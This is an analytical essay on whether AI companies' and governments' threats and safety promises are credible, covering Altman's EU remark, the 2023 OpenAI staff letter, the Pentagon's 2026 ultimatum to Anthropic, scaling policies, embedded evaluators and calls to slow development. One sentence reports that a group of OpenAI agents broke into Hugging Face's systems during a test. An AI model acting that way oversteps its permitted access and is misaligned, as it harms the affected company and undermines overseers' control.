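Better monitoring might not help as much as either side hopes. In a model summarized by the Rising Powers Initiative, a research program on foreign policy, a state watches a rival's nuclear program and waits to attack until a bomb seems imminent. The outcome then depends largely on chance in when the program makes progress and when the watcher finds out, and it can be a surprise bomb or a mistaken war. In this model, better monitoring policies can even encourage a state to seek the bomb, presumably because a watcher that trusts its intelligence can afford to wait longer. AI progress is faster and harder to see than uranium enrichment, so it would leave more to chance.

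The governments in these disputes also agreed about what the weapons could do. Israel and Iraq both knew that an atomic bomb would destroy a city, and disagreed only about who should have one. A government that thinks superintelligence would be safe and hugely valuable would see the danger in the coalition's attack but not in the superintelligence the attack was meant to prevent. It would have more reason to test the declaration than Iraq had to rebuild its program, and it could believe that doing so would harm nobody.

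## Promises and ultimatums in AI disputes

Since 2023, AI companies, their employees and the governments that deal with them have made many threats and promises to one another. Much less was at stake than in a dispute between nuclear powers, but the parties usually made these commitments public, and most of the disputes moved fast enough for outsiders to see whether they kept them. Some were ultimatums to another party, and others were promises by a company to hold back its own AI if it became too dangerous.

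### Altman's remark about leaving Europe

In May 2023 European lawmakers were drafting the EU's AI Act, and Sam Altman worried that it would classify OpenAI's models as high-risk, which carried heavy obligations. He told reporters in London on May 24 that OpenAI would try to comply, but "if we can't comply we will cease operating." Thierry Breton, a senior EU commissioner, publicly called this an attempt at blackmail. Two days after his remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

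If OpenAI could not have met some requirement, Altman's remark would have been a useful warning, but as a threat it was weak. If leaving would have hurt OpenAI more than complying, European officials could see that it would comply. Altman had also done nothing to commit himself. He named no clause or date, and taking the remark back seems to have done him little harm. Google was more convincing that month without making a threat. It opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries but left out the EU, which showed officials that it was willing to stay away, at least for a while.

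OpenAI still operates in Europe, and it may have gained more by lobbying in private than by warning publicly that it might leave. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had earlier urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose models as automatically high-risk, and the final law does not treat them that way. Other companies and some governments also wanted looser rules for these models, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI's arguments mattered.

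### The OpenAI staff letter

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman. By Monday more than 500 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter to the directors, a number that later passed 700. They wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. They said they would do this imminently unless the directors reinstated both men and then resigned themselves. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors who had fired him, kept his seat, so the staff got most, but not all, of what they had demanded.

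The word "may" left the signers a loophole like those Reiter finds in alliance treaties. Their threat to resign was believable anyway, mainly because Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. For example, an engineer who would lose 100 by resigning into unemployment might lose only 20 by moving to Microsoft with her team. The list of names also helped, since someone who would never leave alone might leave with 700 colleagues.

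The letter also contained a reason to expect the threat to fail. According to the signers, the directors had told OpenAI's executives that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission." Directors who believed this had little to fear from losing the company. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would probably have continued the same research there, outside the nonprofit board's oversight. The staff were therefore threatening to deny the board its aim as well as to punish it, which may be why the board gave way.

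Nobody can tell how many OpenAI employees would have resigned. Many hoped to sell their shares soon at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and a mass resignation would have destroyed most of that value.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a contract with the US defense department worth up to $200 million. The company refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. On February 24, 2026, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to accept the department's terms.

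The department threatened to end the contract if Amodei refused. It also threatened either to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would stop military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, or to force the company to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law. Amodei replied on Thursday that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request." He pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

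The government did respond, although the contradiction could have suggested a bluff. On Friday President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. The department formally applied the label the following week. It did not invoke the Defense Production Act. On the night of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which Altman said included similar limits.

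Both sides had committed themselves in public, and both kept their word. The ultimatum was specific, had a deadline and came from officials who meant it, yet Anthropic did not give in. Conceding within three days of a public demand would have been humiliating and might have invited further demands. Refusing also brought the company some benefits, as Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend.

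Anthropic sued in March. On March 26 a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked Trump's order and the supply-chain label, finding that the government had probably punished the company illegally for its public statements. On April 8 an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second label, which the department had applied under a different law. Neither ruling decided the case, but together they let Anthropic keep working with other agencies and left the Pentagon able to exclude it.

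A company that expects a court to intervene has less reason to fear a government's response. Suppose it would lose 200 from a lasting blacklist and 150 from conceding. It should concede if it thinks the blacklist will last. But if it sees a 40% chance that a judge will lift the blacklist at once, its expected loss from refusing is only 120. Foreign governments facing a coalition's threat have no court like this to appeal to.

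The American government can also stop an AI company directly. According to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh 2026), in June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's as well. It had legal authority and the cooperation of companies on its own soil, and it would have neither against a datacenter in China.

### If-then commitments

AI companies have also set red lines for themselves. In an if-then commitment, a developer names a dangerous ability and says what it will do if one of its models gains that ability. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company will add safeguards that block such help, and will delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. As the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes, a group of leading AI companies agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to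 set limits on risk and not to develop models that they couldn't keep within those limits.

Most of these commitments are early drafts. Holden Karnofsky, a researcher who later joined Anthropic, defends publishing them in that state in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). He compares them to the first version of a product, which a company releases to find out what is wrong with it. He acknowledges that they are often vague and have little justification, but he thinks rigorous research could take decades. He argues that critics would do better to ask how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they eventually settle the open questions.

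This is a good argument about managing risk, but promises that companies expect to rewrite are less useful as commitments. A company can rewrite such a promise when it becomes hard to keep, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether the company did so because it had learned something or because a rival was catching up.

Competition is the main reason to expect companies to rewrite their promises. Suppose a company would lose 100 by stopping development if its rivals carry on, but only 20 if they stop too, and would lose 50 by breaking a public promise to stop. It will keep its promise only if the others stop. If every company is in this position and none can be sure what the rest will do, they may all break their promises, even though each would have kept its own if the others had.

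### How the frameworks changed

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter protections at each higher level. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models advanced faster than its ability to protect them. It also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would not have to set the next threshold under pressure after a model had already crossed it.

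Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024. In a footnote, it allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, since its own models would then add little to the risk. In May 2025 it kept the policy's central promise by releasing Claude Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3 protections, the first model to receive them, after tests suggested that the model might help novices make biological weapons.

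Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that Anthropic's current policy included general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning-sign tests that the company had promised in 2023. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the company had published descriptions of its major changes. Anthropic had mentioned this change in a marked-up document linked from its version history, but not on the main page. People noticed the change only after a journalist compared the versions, and an audience can't penalize a company for dropping a promise if hardly anyone notices.

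On February 24, 2026, the day Hegseth issued his ultimatum, Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It dropped the promise to hold back models whenever Anthropic couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, and instead promised regular public reports on risk and a plan for improving safeguards. According to TIME, Anthropic would still delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

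In the same week, Anthropic refused a government demand at great risk to its business and gave up a promise that might have let rivals overtake it. The purpose of each promise may explain the difference better than the size of the potential loss, since Anthropic told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars. Anthropic could keep its own models out of mass surveillance whatever its rivals did. But it could not prevent a catastrophe by stopping alone if another company built the same system a few months later. A company that had promised to stop for everyone's safety might honestly conclude that keeping the promise would no longer help.

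OpenAI took a similar position earlier, in April 2025, when it wrote in its Preparedness Framework that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The announcement would at least let critics respond.

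Clauses that let a company relax its safety rules if a rival releases a dangerous system without safeguards make each promise depend on the least careful company. If OpenAI has five rivals and each has an independent 20% chance of releasing such a system, the chance that at least one does is 67%. OpenAI could then relax its own rules, and any other company with a similar clause could follow. Still, a company that states its exceptions in advance misleads people less than one that promises to stop no matter what and then doesn't.

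California has made some of these promises legally binding. SB 53, a state law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for this law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. Fines may make a company's promises more credible, but a company also has reason to promise less in a document that a court can enforce.

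### The call to slow down together

If competition makes a promise too hard for one company to keep, the companies could make it together. In June 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, proposed a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI work (Quartz, 2026). They cited arms control treaties as a model and wrote that the companies would need a credible way to show they had slowed. Scientific American quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that Anthropic meant it and thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. Employees of several AI companies also signed an open letter asking for the ability to slow development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a supportive statement from OpenAI.

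Amodei went further on September 12 in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had begun to speed up AI research, and in July a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during what was supposed to be a test. He thought a similar group with greater abilities could do catastrophic damage within six to twelve months. His plan had three steps:

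1. Each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments where the law made this difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which did not depend on anyone else. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, endorsed the essay the same day. Altman said that OpenAI would also let in outside evaluators, but soon added that pacing did not mean stopping, according to the Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Amodei had said the same about his own plan. Neither man had named a point at which his company would halt, so their agreement did not commit either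 of them to halting.

### Evaluators as a way of being believed

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. They would have desks, badges, company laptops and roughly the same permissions as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. In theory, this addresses the problem Bagwell identified, that a commitment is of little use if the other side can't see whether anyone has made it. An outside evaluator could report that a training run had started early or that staff had skipped a safety test.

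METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, provided an early test. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported on November 5 that the company's AI was improving roughly twice as fast as in previous years, judged by scores on well-specified tests. They attributed most of the increase to help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that readers couldn't check this because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public version. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the evidence was proprietary and could help competitors speed up their research.

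Anthropic let METR publish a conclusion that could alarm regulators. But METR depends on Anthropic for access, and outsiders have to trust both of them about the missing data. Mowshowitz thinks the companies have not delivered everything that "employee-like access" implied, partly because they have trade secrets to protect from one another.

Embedded evaluators make it easier to see when Anthropic breaks a promise, but they don't make breaking it harder, because Anthropic could ask them to leave. Outsiders would notice if it did, just as they would notice a government turning inspectors away from a datacenter. The embarrassment is probably the strongest penalty this arrangement creates, and it would be greater if a law required the evaluators or if rival companies had them too.

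### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Washington and Beijing did not immediately join the slowdown. Parekh summed up the reaction on the weekend of Amodei's first essay as "Washington and Beijing pass." The American government answered on September 29, when Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. As quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, they committed their companies to four layers of controls:

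- internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, covering cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the voluntary AI safety accord he signed with six tech companies "morally binding," but its signatories set no penalty for breaking it, according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor in Sydney, objected that it let companies "define what counts as safety." Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’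 accord* notes.

By the standards of the theory, the accord is mostly cheap talk. No signatory promised to stop at any threshold. Each company chooses its own auditor and doesn't have to show the results to outsiders. But outsiders can partly check some of what the signatories agreed to. A journalist can ask whether a company has named an auditor or set up a board committee, and the company would be embarrassed if it hadn't.

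They also wrote that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Companies had made voluntary pledges at the White House once before, in the *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), and said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. Three years later, the companies were making voluntary pledges again, and Trump had just told the United Nations that he rejected regulating AI in advance. A company that expected no law would have little reason to fear that breaking its pledge would lead to one.

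Trump's remarks at the signing ceremony were less reassuring to China. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said, adding that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A Chinese official could conclude that the American companies still meant to win and were promising only to be careful as they did so. Amodei's third step had a similar problem, because he wanted to coordinate with China on safety while keeping American controls on chip exports. China's government has taken part in the talks on AI and a warning channel, but it has not publicly promised to slow its own companies in return.

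### The delayed training run

Amodei announced on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks and could be extended if Anthropic was unhappy with its progress on security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had caused it. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable.

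In Fearon's terms, the delay is closer to a sunk cost than to tied hands, because Anthropic gives up the time now and faces no penalty for resuming in January. Like a coalition's spending on satellites, the delay is informative only if a careless company would not give up as much to gain a reputation for caution. A careful company might, because it also values the safety work it can do in the meantime.

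Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on November 19, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise is weak evidence that investors weren't worried about the delay, because an index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

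Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, by an independent blogger, raises a more serious objection. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when the training starts, so the company is the only source for both dates. The blogger also noticed that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a business risk in its October 26 share prospectus. This makes the delay easier to believe, since a false statement in a prospectus can lead to legal penalties. It also shows that Anthropic was not making a new sacrifice on November 30. Embedded evaluators could in principle confirm the start date, which would answer the objection about the schedule.

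Six weeks is also much shorter than the slowdown some forecasters think is necessary. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project call Amodei's essay a step in the right direction. But they think that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need international coordination. Anthropic's delay also isn't a complete halt, because its smaller-scale research continues. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledged this in a note to his essay and said the research would make up for part of the delay but by no means all of it.

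Lifland and his colleagues want the United States to make a much larger sacrifice by pausing AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious. The United States would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development, but as slowly as it could without falling behind. Beijing could see a pause by every American company more easily than one company postponing a training run, and the United States would give up far more. A government that only wanted to win would probably not pause, so Beijing could learn something about American intentions if the United States did.

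OpenAI replied to the essay within hours. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and said OpenAI would publish its own figures despite their commercial value.

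Companies could make this kind of red line fairly precise by comparing a model's perplexity score with an agreed limit before continuing. But rivals would have to test their models on the same text and keep it out of the training data, and a company could report a score from a weaker model. Two models with the same score might also have quite different abilities after different further training.

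OpenAI also said that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at real competitive cost," while its rivals kept working. On September 28 it halted the release of one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. So companies sometimes hold back without a guarantee that others will. But Anthropic and OpenAI both did so temporarily and at times they chose, which is easier than keeping a promise that takes effect when a rival is about to overtake them.

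### The promise to stop

In the November essay, Amodei argued that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. One of his reasons was that he believes AI can be built safely, and he added in parentheses that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." OpenAI similarly said the same day that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control.

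If Amodei means it, his sentence is a warning in the sense used earlier, since a company that thought its product would kill everyone would have its own reasons to stop. But the red line is a belief inside the company, and nobody outside can say which evidence would change Amodei's mind. He hasn't named any. Anthropic's 2023 policy at least tied its pause to tests and protections that outsiders could read about. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he expects to find out in time if it can't.

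Outsiders therefore learn little from the sentence. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic would stop. If a company that would stop has a 95% chance of writing such a sentence, and one that wouldn't has a 90% chance, the observer should raise the estimate only to about 51%. Outsiders would learn much more if Anthropic published which results would make it stop and let METR say whether it had seen them.

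Competition would also make this promise hardest to keep when it mattered most. By the time Anthropic's leaders concluded that nobody could build AI safely, they would probably have a very capable model and rivals close behind them. They would have to tell the shareholders of a newly public company that its main product had no future. They might also reason, as Kaplan did in February, that stopping alone would not help.

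Anthropic's employees may be best able to hold it to its promise. Amodei writes that many of them joined because of the company's reputation for responsible practices, and they would see the evidence before the public did. The OpenAI staff letter of 2023 showed that AI researchers can force a company's leaders to reverse a decision within days. But those researchers had well-paid jobs waiting at Microsoft and were demanding the return of a chief executive who wanted to keep building. Employees who wanted their company to stop would have to threaten to leave the industry, and some of their colleagues could replace them.
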